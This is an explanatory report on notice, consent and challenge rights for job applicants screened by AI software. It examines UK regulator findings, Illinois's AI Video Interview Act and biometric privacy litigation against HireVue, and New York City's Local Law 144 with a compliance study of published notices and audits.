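# Consent and notice when people are evaluated by AI that they cannot question

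## Notice, consent and challenge when software screens applicants

An AI screener is software that scores, ranks or filters people for a decision, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Employers use screeners to sort job applications, and usually get them from a separate company, the vendor. Applicants rarely know the criteria, and they cannot question or persuade the software. Lawmakers have responded mainly with two duties. The more common is notice, which requires the employer to tell applicants about the screener. Some laws also require consent, as Illinois does before AI analyses a video interview. Both duties are familiar from privacy law, where people can often refuse with little consequence, but a job applicant who refuses may lose the chance of being hired.

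### From CV to score

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, describes a typical application in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. Applicants with high scores may get an interview with the hiring manager, while those below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at their application.

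Some screening software does much more than match words. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers told the regulator that they score written answers, interview transcripts and performance in behaviour games. They also said that some software evaluates the language, tone and content of a person's speech on video to predict a personality type. One company received about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. It tested everyone who met the basic requirements and used their answers to estimate whether they had the personality traits it thought desirable.

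The employer sees a score, often with a few lines of text. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International opened free trial accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Its researchers posted ten identical listings for each of two jobs and sent a copy of the same CV to each listing. On Talenteria, one CV for one legal post scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, so the same CV could fall above or below a rejection threshold of 6. When the researchers set that threshold, the platform rejected two technologist candidates who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Each score came with a written summary, but neither platform explained how it had calculated the score from the CV.

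Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and made the fair point that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since moved to a newer model and let recruiters override scores, so the numbers may not describe its present product. Privacy International answered that human reviewers can at least explain their reasoning. For notice, this matters more than the spread of the scores, because an employer cannot give an applicant an explanation it does not have.

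Applicants in the UK learn little about the software that screens them. The ICO found that they could generally tell they were dealing with an automated tool, because they had to sit its tests, but that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to inform them. Some employers merely referred applicants to another company's privacy policy. Many did not believe they were making automated decisions, so they did not fully inform applicants about the decisions, the logic behind them or their likely consequences. The ICO thought many of these employers were wrong. Its *Recruitment rewired* summarises the evidence, which came from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator. Such volunteers are probably not the most careless employers, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

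### How common screening is

Published figures range from about a quarter of employers to nine in ten, mostly because the surveys count different things. The most useful recent survey is *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals. In December 2025, SHRM surveyed its research panel and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in the text and 1,722 in the methodology.) SHRM counts writing job postings and scheduling interviews as recruiting, along with screening and matching résumés, so the share that screened with AI was presumably somewhat below 27%. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. Large employers also receive many applications, so an applicant is probably more likely to be screened by AI than the share of employers using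 it suggests.

A survey attached to a hiring experiment, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), supports this. Of its 1,725 respondents, 36% used AI for HR purposes weekly or daily, and 26% never did. The much higher figures deserve caution. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, reported that 58% of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members used AI to screen résumés. Privacy International repeats an estimate that 90% of employers use "some form of automated or algorithmic system" to rank or deselect people, which could include a simple keyword filter.

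### What an employer can offer the applicant

Notice means telling a person that an employer will use, or has used, an AI screener on them, with whatever detail the law requires. Applicants who are told beforehand can still prepare, ask for different treatment or withdraw. After the decision, notice only helps them correct or dispute it. An employer sends an adverse action notice after deciding against someone, or just before, which allows that person to seek a correction.

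Consent is a person's agreement to be evaluated by AI, and it is valid only if it is informed and freely given. A general explanation covers what the screener measures and how the employer uses the score, and it can accompany a notice before the decision. An explanation of why a particular applicant scored 5.5 can be given only after the result.

An alternative process lets someone who refuses the AI be considered another way, such as by human review from the outset. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and seeking to have it reversed. With recourse, the old decision stands, but the applicant changes their own situation, perhaps by earning a certificate that the screener scores favorably, so that a future decision comes out differently.

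### The conditions of valid consent

To consent, a person must know and understand what they are agreeing to, be able to refuse without penalty, and be able to change their mind. UK data protection law similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it without giving a reason. Hiring makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

Information is the easiest thing to give applicants, but some employers still don't provide enough of it. The ICO's *Lawful basis* describes an employer that relied on consent for a behavioural assessment without saying what personal information the assessment collected or how the employer would use it. Even a careful description may go out of date. Privacy International quotes Talenteria as saying that it releases a new version of its product about once a month, sometimes with changes to the scoring logic.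 A person who agrees to one version may therefore be scored by the next.

It is harder for applicants to understand how the software scores them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes two sources of opacity. Some models rely on statistical patterns so complex that experts struggle to follow them, and some companies keep the workings secret to protect their trade secrets. A vendor could end the secrecy by publishing more, but that would do little to make a complex model understandable. When Privacy International added a language requirement to a job on Manatal, the test candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. An applicant could not have predicted this even after reading every document the platform offered.

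Consent also requires freedom to refuse, and unequal power undermines this condition most. The employer sets the terms, and an applicant who rejects them gives up the chance of the job. The ICO told employers that consent was unlikely to be a suitable legal basis at most stages of recruitment, because applicants may feel that refusing will stop them from progressing. The employer with the behavioural assessment offered a "not consenting" option, but anyone who chose it had to give a reason by email and was then telephoned about it by the recruitment team. The ICO held that this was not valid consent. It allowed for narrow exceptions, such as a specialist role for which people routinely expect an automated skills test. It also said that applicants could refuse freely if they had a clear alternative without automated decisions and faced no disadvantage for choosing it. New York City's Local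 Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to give notice, but they must offer an alternative only if another law requires it.

The freedom to apply elsewhere, which a defender of take-it-or-leave-it terms can cite, is worth less if other employers use the same screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications to employers that all used one provider's models, and found that the same people were rejected everywhere more often than they would have been if each employer had decided independently. An earlier study of large American employers, which probably used a mixture of methods and vendors, found no such excess. Both datasets cover 2019–2020 but differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests, but does not establish, that the shared provider caused the excess. If it did, an applicant who leaves one employer because of its screening software may face the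 same vendor's models at the next.

The ability to withdraw consent adds little by itself. Withdrawing before the software has produced a score has the same consequences as refusing, and once a low score has ended the application, it is too late to withdraw. Withdrawal helps only if the employer discards the score and considers the person in some other way.

### The older argument about privacy consent

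These difficulties are not limited to hiring, and privacy scholars had described most of them before AI screeners were common. The best-known statement is by the law professor Daniel Solove, whose *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) criticised an approach in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. Solove wrote that under this approach, consent legitimises nearly any collection or use of data. He argued that people are bad at such choices, and that even a rational, well-informed person could not manage them, because too many organisations ask and the harm builds up across all of them. Correlated rejection by one vendor's models is a close parallel, because no single agreement looks dangerous.

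The dilemma in his title is that consent is often not meaningful, but a paternalistic rule forbidding the practice denies people the choice even more directly. In hiring, a ban on all screeners would override many people's preferences. People surveyed for the ICO were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs and accepted that it can make choices fairer and more consistent, though they also feared new biases and were wary of online behavioural assessments.

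The most quoted number in this debate is 244 hours a year, the estimated time the average American would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. It comes from a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and her professor Lorrie Cranor. According to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, McDonald had asked what would happen if everybody read every policy on every site they visited, and Cranor replied, "Don't be ridiculous, that would never happen." The ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* bases the total on an average policy of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read, and an estimated 1,462 websites visited a year. That works out to about 40 minutes of reading a day.

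This estimate only partly applies to job applications. Few people apply for 1,462 jobs a year, and applicants have far more reason to read a notice about a job they want than the policy of a website they are visiting briefly. Reading time is therefore probably a weaker objection here than the lack of choice, since an applicant could read and understand everything and still have no acceptable way to refuse.

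### The case for notice

Notice still has value, and the best argument for it holds even when applicants have no choice. Part of that argument is that an employer that judges people by a hidden process disrespects them by treating them as material to sort. Abiri argues that people accept power over them as legitimate when they can understand the reasons for decisions and get a credible review, and that without reasons even accurate decisions seem arbitrary.

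Some experimental evidence supports this. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent bias audit. Offering a human review after rejection raised the probability that a participant chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and this effect hardly changed as the error rate rose. If people wanted a review only to correct mistakes, the effect should have been larger for systems that made more mistakes. Offering a human evaluation from the start and offering an explanation each added about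 13 points, and these effects also hardly changed with the error rate.

Participants made hypothetical choices, and even the lowest error rate was 10%, so they always had some mistakes to worry about. The features tested did not include notice alone. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for giving applicants something they can use than for merely telling them that software is screening them.

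Notice lets disabled applicants ask for adjustments. Someone with a stammer may do badly when software scores the tone of recorded speech, and someone who types slowly may do badly in a timed game. Both may have a legal right to an adjustment or a different test, but they will not know to ask unless the notice describes the format before the assessment. A notice saying only that the employer "may use AI" does not give them that information.

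Finally, notices can be useful to people other than applicants. A regulator can compare a published notice with what the employer does. Journalists and researchers can count notices and find out which vendors employers use, and a lawyer with several rejected clients can check whether the same screener evaluated them all. New York City's law made such a survey possible. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the public notices and audit reports of 391 employers. These uses do not depend on any individual applicant reading or refusing anything, but the notices must be public, or at least collected by somebody, and specific enough to check.

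### Five questions for each law and case

Laws, lawsuits and experiments in this area differ a good deal in what they require or test. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. Does the applicant find out? A notice counts if it reaches the person, and it counts for more if it arrives while they can still act on it.
2. Can they understand what they are told? The test is whether an ordinary applicant would know what the screener measures and what the employer does with the score.
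3. Can they refuse without losing the chance? This takes an alternative process that the employer really operates and that carries no penalty.
4. Can they contest the result? An applicant needs some reasons to argue against, and a person with the authority to reverse the decision.
5. Does anyone enforce the rule? A regulator may do it, or the law may give applicants a private right of action, meaning that they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Employers do not always know that there is a rule to follow: in American states with laws on AI in employment, SHRM found that 57% of HR professionals were unaware of them, and only 12% reported having put policies in place to comply.

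## Illinois's consent rule for AI-scored video interviews

In a recorded video interview, an applicant answers set questions alone on camera and sends the recording to the employer. Software can score the answers before a recruiter watches them. Since 2020, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* has required employers filling jobs in Illinois to get the applicant's consent to this scoring. The original law has only three short sections besides the one that gives its title.

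### What the employer has to do

The main duties are in section 5, the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, which took effect on 1 January 2020. It covers an employer that asks applicants to record video interviews, uses AI to analyse the recordings they submit, and is filling a position based in Illinois. Coverage depends on where the job is rather than where the applicant lives, so the Act does not protect a Chicagoan who applies for a job in Ohio. The Act does not cover software that ranks CVs or scores games. It probably does not cover live video calls either, even if the employer records them, because the applicant does not submit a video.

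Before the interview, the employer must notify each applicant that AI "may be used" to analyse the video and consider their fitness for the position. Applicants therefore find out while they can still act on the information. But the word "may" weakens the notice, because an employer can send the same notice to everyone, including people whose videos no software will score. Applicants learn only that AI analysis is possible.

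The employer must also explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants". The Act does not specify how detailed this explanation must be. An employer could arguably satisfy the wording by writing that its software uses machine learning to assess communication and problem-solving. But "characteristics" could mean either what the software measures, such as word choice and pitch, or the traits it infers from those measurements. An applicant with a stammer needs to know what is measured, but an employer may list only the traits. The employer does not have to give the pass mark, the vendor's name or any evidence that the score predicts job performance.

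After receiving this information, the applicant must consent to evaluation by the program "as described in the information provided". Under that wording, if an employer describes software that scores the content of answers and later switches to software that also scores tone of voice, the earlier consent arguably does not cover the new program. But the Act does not require written consent, so an employer might well treat a click on "continue" as agreement. The Act also gives applicants no express right to withdraw consent. Section 5 ends by prohibiting employers from using AI to evaluate applicants who have not consented.

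Employers may share the recorded interview only with people "whose expertise or technology is necessary" to evaluate the applicant's fitness for a position, which allows them to send it to the vendor whose software scores it. The Act has no express rule on whether the vendor may also use the video to train its next model.

If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the interview within 30 days, including backups, and instruct everyone who received a copy, including any vendor, to do the same. Those recipients must comply. This is the most precise duty in the Act, but its wording covers only videos, not the scores that software has derived from them. Deleting the recording also doesn't reverse a rejection. An applicant who wants to dispute a score should probably wait before requesting deletion, since the recording may be their best evidence.

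### What the Act leaves out

The Illinois General Assembly did not define artificial intelligence in the Act. A program that transcribes an answer and counts keywords may or may not qualify, and the employer has to make the initial decision. The legislature has since defined AI, but only for the employment part of the state's Human Rights Act.

A more serious omission is that the Act does not require employers to offer applicants who refuse another form of evaluation. An employer may not score these applicants with AI, but it can close their applications and still comply. The Act also does not expressly require consent to be freely given, whereas European regulators doubt that people can consent freely to an employer with so much power over them.

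Applicants who agree and then score poorly also have no right under the Act to see their score, learn the reasons for it or ask for human review.

The Act has no enforcement provisions. It sets no fine, names no agency to investigate complaints and gives applicants no private right of action. If an employer scored an applicant's video without asking, the applicant would have to persuade a court that the Act implies a right to sue, or find another law to sue under.

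### What refusing costs

An invented example shows how much the missing alternative can matter. Suppose an applicant finds 50 suitable openings, 30 of which require an AI-scored video interview, and has an independent 3% chance of an offer at each opening. The chance of getting no offers is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so the chance of getting at least one is about 78%.

Now suppose the applicant refuses every AI interview and the 30 employers drop the application, leaving 20 openings. The chance of no offer rises to 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one offer falls to about 46%. The expected number of offers falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

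| What happens at the 30 employers with AI interviews | Chance of at least one offer from all 50 |
|---|---|
| The applicant consents everywhere | 78% |
| The applicant refuses one employer, which drops the application | 77.5% |
| The applicant refuses all 30, and they drop the application | 46% |
| The applicant refuses all 30, and human review gives a 1% chance at each | 60% |
| The applicant refuses all 30, and human review gives the same 3% chance at each | 78% |

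A single refusal lowers an applicant's chances by less than one percentage point, which may be why an employer can think of its own request as harmless. The losses add up when an applicant refuses consistently, as a person with a settled objection to AI evaluation would. In the table, a poor alternative process recovers less than half of what the applicant loses by refusing, so it matters whether human reviewers take these applications seriously.

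Assuming that the employers' decisions are independent may overstate how much refusal lowers an applicant's chance of an offer. If all 30 employers instead used one model that treated the applicant identically, there would be a 3% chance of 30 offers and a 97% chance of none. Consenting would then give a 47% chance of at least one offer, against 46% for refusing. The difference is small because 30 interviews scored this way would improve the applicant's chances little more than one would. Real job searches presumably fall between these extremes, but applicants cannot easily work out where because the Act does not require employers to say whose software they use.

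### Three years without a report

The legislature amended the Act in 2021 to check for racial bias. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047*, in force since 1 January 2022, requires some employers to record the race and ethnicity of applicants who get an in-person interview after the AI analysis, those who do not, and those who are hired. These employers must send the data to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by 31 December each year. The department must report to the governor and the legislature by the following 1 July on whether the data show racial bias.

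The duty falls only on an employer that relies "solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview. If a recruiter spends a few seconds approving the software's list, the employer has grounds to argue that it did not rely solely on the AI. The ICO found much the same view among British employers. On a literal reading, the Illinois duty also does not apply if the next stage is a phone call or a live video interview.

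Employers reported no data to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity for the first three years. The department's director, Kristin Richards (2023), reported this to the governor and legislature for the year ending 30 November 2022. Richards (2024) gave the same result for the following year, as did the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year after that. The catalogue entry for the department's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) describes the reporting duty but does not show whether employers submitted any data.

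The zeros don't prove that employers ignore the law, or that none of them lets AI decide alone. Every employer that scores videos may also have a recruiter review the results, in which case none owed a report. Or some may rely on the software alone and have chosen not to report it, or have never heard of the duty. Ignorance is quite plausible, given SHRM's findings on awareness of such laws.

The department would need to know how many employers owed a report to choose between these explanations, but its own reports don't give that number. Receiving no reports could mean that no employer owed one or that many failed to file. Missing notices under New York City's Local Law 144 are similarly ambiguous. The legislature could remove much of the doubt by requiring every employer that uses AI on video interviews to file a return, even if only to declare that a human makes the decision.

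The reports cover only the demographic data, so an employer could file them correctly without ever asking an applicant for consent. An employer could also ask every applicant and not have to file a report. Illinois doesn't collect figures on how many applicants receive the notice, how many refuse, or what happens to those who refuse.

### A consent law that people can enforce

Another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), covers some of the same interviews and lets people sue over violations. It governs data taken from a person's body, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Gerbie, Kingsbury and Heldut's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), a complaint filed for an applicant who sued under the act, sets out its terms. Before collecting such data, a company must tell the person in writing that it will do so, why and for how long, and must obtain a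 written release. It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them. The complaint gives the damages as $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each wilful or reckless one.

Damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) make a lawsuit practical even though few applicants could show that a face scan had cost them money. If 1,000 people each proved one violation, the company would owe between $1 million and $5 million. BIPA also applies directly to vendors, whereas the Video Interview Act requires only the employer to ask for consent.

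In other respects BIPA gives an applicant less. Whether it applies depends on the kind of data, not on the use of AI, so software that scores only the words in a transcript may never trigger it. A company that scans faces must state its purpose, but the terms in the complaint don't require it to explain how the scoring works. BIPA does not solve the problem of refusal either. Gerbie, Kingsbury and Heldut themselves wrote that a company could comply with "a single, signed sheet of paper". An employer that makes signing the sheet a condition of the interview would apparently meet that standard, and the applicant would face the same choice as before.

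### HireVue and its face scans

The defendant in that lawsuit, HireVue, is a Utah vendor whose platform records interviews for employers and can score them. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about two years before the suit. HireVue claimed that its tools could measure qualities like "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", but EPIC argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. The lawsuit cited a HireVue statement that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score.

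HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company had stopped in March 2020, after internal research showed that visual analysis added little to the assessments once language analysis had improved. EPIC linked the decision to its own complaint and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. Both explanations may be partly true. The Illinois consent rule had taken effect two months before HireVue stopped, but the company's stated reason concerned prediction rather than consent.

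Whatever the reason HireVue stopped analysing faces, the change protected every later applicant, including those who would not have dared to refuse. But the change was limited, as WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) pointed out that HireVue still used intonation and behaviour.

Kristen Deyerler applied to the tutoring company Varsity Tutors and interviewed through HireVue's platform in about September 2019, before the Video Interview Act took effect. On 27 January 2022 she sued HireVue in a state court in Chicago, on behalf of everyone whose biometric data its interview software had captured in Illinois. She alleged that HireVue had scanned her face to produce a score without telling her or getting her written consent. The case was in federal court by 10 March, according to Law360's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), and five more applicants later joined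 her suit.

Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reported HireVue's reply that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had collected no visual data, and so had involved no face scan. A former HireVue executive stated that the scoring software was an optional extra that most customers did not buy, and that only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, had gone through it. If he was right, the other five sued over an analysis that was never run on them. The mistake would be understandable, because an applicant facing a camera cannot see whether software will score the recording, but a clear notice before each interview would have told them.

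Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on HireVue's motion to dismiss *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* on 26 February 2024. He first held that an Illinois court could hear the case because HireVue had knowingly sold its software to a company headquartered in Chicago. On the claims themselves, he had to set aside the executive's statement and assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

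HireVue argued that the Video Interview Act ruled out claims under BIPA, because courts sometimes let a specific law override a general one and the Act deals specifically with AI and video interviews. Of HireVue's arguments, this one mattered most for other applicants. The Act gives them no right to sue, so they would have lost the right they already had under BIPA. The judge rejected the argument. The two laws set different duties on consent, retention and disclosure, but a company can be bound by both, and nothing in the Act suggested that the legislature had meant to limit BIPA.

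HireVue also argued that its scans were not "biometric identifiers" because it did not use them to identify particular people, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2024). The judge answered that BIPA's definition includes face geometry and that the plaintiffs had alleged that HireVue collected it, which was enough at this stage. He let them pursue claims that HireVue had no public retention policy, collected the data without consent and passed it to storage companies. He dismissed the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from the data, because selling software is different from selling the data and the plaintiffs had not explained how the profit harmed them individually.

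The plaintiffs amended their complaint again, and the judge refused to dismiss the new version in about November 2025. On 20 January 2026, the two sides jointly filed for dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Only three plaintiffs remained by then. After almost four years, no court had decided whether HireVue scanned anyone's face or whether any applicant had validly agreed to it. The 2024 ruling is still useful to other applicants, although it is one trial judge's decision on a preliminary motion.

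### The notice duty of 2026

A much broader Illinois rule took effect on 1 January 2026, nineteen days before the HireVue case ended. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, better known as HB 3773, amended the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on protected grounds, or use zip codes as a proxy for those grounds. They must also give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment.

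The new law fills some of the gaps in the Video Interview Act. It covers every kind of AI screener and defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Failing to give notice is a civil rights violation, which the Department of Human Rights can pursue. But the law does not require employers to get applicants' consent.

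It is unclear whether the law protects job applicants at all. Employers owe the notice to "an employee", which the Human Rights Act defines to include people who work for pay, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but the definition does not mention ordinary job applicants. The legislature wrote "job applicant or employee" when it meant both elsewhere in the same part of the Act, such as in the rules on pregnancy, so the omission is less likely to be careless drafting.

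There is a good argument that the notice duty also covers applicants. The duty expressly extends to recruitment and hiring, and notice about hiring is of little use to people who already have the job, unless they are seeking another post with the same employer. This is also the usual reading. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), an update from a law firm that advises employers, describes the duty as owed to applicants and employees, as does Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the definition would support an employer that told applicants nothing.

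The state then tried to settle the question by regulation. HB 3773 requires the Illinois Department of Human Rights to adopt rules on when and how employers must give notice. The department published a draft, *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), on 15 May 2026, four and a half months after the duty began, and invited comments until 29 June (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). The draft would have required notice to employees "including prospective employees".

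For applicants, the notice would have had to appear in the job posting, so they could have read it before deciding whether to apply. It would also have had to appear on any website where the employer normally posts notices, with a conspicuous link from the home page. The draft listed what the notice must contain:

- the developer of the AI system and, where applicable, the product name and vendor
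- the employment decision that the system influences
- the system's purpose and the categories of personal information it collects or processes
- the types of job for which the employer uses it
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so

An applicant with a disability would have learned whom to ask for a different test, and outsiders could have seen from the postings which vendors employers use. Employers would have had to keep their notices and records of their AI use for three years. With those records, an investigator could check whether an employer that gave no notice had used AI. The demographic reports under the Video Interview Act do not allow that check.

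The draft would not have required employers to explain a score. An employer could have met the duty to state the system's purpose by writing that the system scores résumés against preset criteria, without listing the criteria. The department expressly protected trade secrets in that part of the notice. The draft contained no right to refuse or to have a human review the result. It left the Video Interview Act in place, so employers would still have needed consent to score recorded interviews.

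The draft's scope is debatable. It required notice whenever a system's output "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, and its examples ranged from searching résumés for particular terms to analysing facial expressions. Seyfarth thought this would cover AI that plays even a peripheral part in a human decision. The draft exempted uses that are "merely incidental" to the decision, but it did not explain how to distinguish them from uses that influence it. Such a broad duty would at least have been harder for employers to avoid by adding a recruiter at the end of the process, as they can under the demographic reporting rule.

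On 2 June 2026, less than three weeks after publication, the department halted the process and called off the public hearing planned for 10 June. It said it needed to continue working with other state agencies and gave no new date. Seyfarth describes the rules as temporarily withdrawn, while another employment law firm, Ogletree Deakins (2026), calls them postponed and considers the effect unclear.

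Both firms told employers that the statutory duty to give notice still applies. Employers must therefore give it without official rules on its timing, form or content, and it is still unclear whether they must notify outside applicants. For recorded video interviews, the 2020 Act still requires an explanation and consent, and employers may still reject applicants who refuse.

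## New York City's notice law and what job seekers could find

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to notify applicants who live in the city, but not to get their consent before AI scores them. Employers must also publish a summary of a yearly bias audit, an independent calculation of how the tool's results differ by sex and race or ethnicity.

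Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains how the law was meant to work. An applicant would see that an employer used AI, read the audit to check whether the software was likely to be biased against her, and decide whether to apply. Employers would then choose less biased software to avoid losing applicants. This only works if people can find the notices, and a group of researchers tested whether they could a few months after enforcement began.

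### What employers must tell applicants

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to give notice at least ten business days before using an automated employment decision tool. The notice must state that the employer will use the tool to assess the applicant, and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider. It must also explain how to ask for an alternative selection process or an accommodation, such as a different test for a disabled person. This notice is firmer than the "may be used" notice that Illinois accepts for video interviews.

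Applicants can find out a little more by asking in writing. The employer must then describe the type of data the tool collects, the source of the data and how long the employer keeps them, unless its website already gives this information. The employer has 30 days to reply, so an applicant who writes on the day she receives the notice may be scored before she gets an answer.

The law's notice period of ten business days may give an applicant no time to think before she is scored. An employer can put the notice in the job posting, send it by post or email, or place it on the employment section of its website. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a website notice does not have to name a particular job. The ten days run from the day the notice went up, regardless of when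 the employer advertised the job. An employer that posted a general notice in July 2023 can therefore advertise a job and score an applicant on the same day. An applicant who applied through LinkedIn may never have opened the page with the notice.

The employer owes the notice only to applicants who live in the city, and only for jobs linked to the city, such as those done at least part of the time in an office there or fully remote jobs attached to a city office. If software ranks a Brooklyn resident and a New Jersey resident for the same job in Manhattan, the employer has to tell only the Brooklyn resident about it.

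People who have not yet applied get no notice either. According to the department's answers, the law does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or picks people to invite to apply. Someone the software passes over does not learn that there was a selection.

### The right to ask for another process

The law requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but this does not guarantee that a candidate can refuse the AI and still be considered. Under the department's final rules, which the City of New York publishes with the law, the notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation under other laws, "if available". Nothing in the rules requires an employer to provide an alternative process.

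Under Local Law 144, an applicant can ask for an alternative process, but the employer can refuse. Neither the law nor the rules set a deadline for an answer or forbid the employer to hold the request against the applicant. A disabled applicant may be entitled to an accommodation, but under disability law rather than Local Law 144. The department's answers for employers mention instructions for requesting an accommodation but not the alternative process.

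Under New York City's law, a job seeker can request an alternative process, but the employer can refuse. She can withdraw her application, but she has no right to opt out in the usual sense. Lawyers sometimes describe the law more generously. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative process.

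### How two employers can use the same tool under different rules

An AEDT has to produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and the employer has to use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rules, an employer does this if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else
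- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision

A hypothetical example shows how the rule on weight can matter. Two employers buy the same screening software, and each combines its score with a recruiter's rating and a work sample. Both reject anyone whose combined score is below 70. An applicant to both scores 40 out of 100 on the software and 80 on each of the other two criteria.

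| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI score | 40% | one third |
| Weight of the recruiter's rating | 30% | one third |
| Weight of the work sample | 30% | one third |
| The applicant's total | 64 | 66.7 |
| Outcome | Rejection | Rejection |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | Apparently not |

Without the software, she would have scored 80 at both companies and passed. Employer A must notify her and publish an audit. Employer B apparently has to do neither, because it gives the AI score no more weight than the other criteria. Her lawyer could argue that the score overruled the other two results, but Employer B never drew a separate conclusion from them. Consumer Reports likewise reads the rule to mean that a company that analyses an applicant's voice and body language with AI is "off the hook" if it treats a couple of other factors as equally important.

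To avoid coverage under this test, an employer has to give something else at least as much weight as the score. Adding a recruiter who looks only at the score and approves it is not enough, though that might be enough to avoid the Illinois reporting rule. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, writes that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the "predominant role".

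The rules also cover only software in which a computer at least partly identifies the model's inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters. If a recruiter chooses the keywords and sets the points for each, the filter probably falls outside the law, even if it rejects hundreds of people without anyone reading their applications.

An applicant cannot see how much weight each hiring criterion is given, and the official weights may not match how the decision is made. A manager who is supposed to treat three criteria equally may look mainly at the one expressed as a number. Consumer Reports points out that it is unclear how anyone would discover this.

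### What 155 students found

The main evidence on whether applicants can find the notices comes from *Null Compliance*, by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. They combined employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates with the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from a pilot search. After removing companies far from New York, they drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511 employers.

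The 155 investigators were students in a large lecture course who took part for extra credit. After an hour's training, they searched as a job seeker might, using each employer's website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers told them to record anything that might plausibly be an audit report or a notice, then checked their submissions. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, and found two more audit reports that way.

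| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Among employers with city jobs, about one in twenty had an audit report and slightly fewer had a notice. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

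Even these figures may be too high for ordinary employers. The pilot had found audit reports from 14 employers, and the researchers deliberately put the pilot's employers on their list. If all 14 stayed on it, a random sample of 391 out of 511 would include about 11 of them, so most of the 18 reports could have come from employers already known to publish one.

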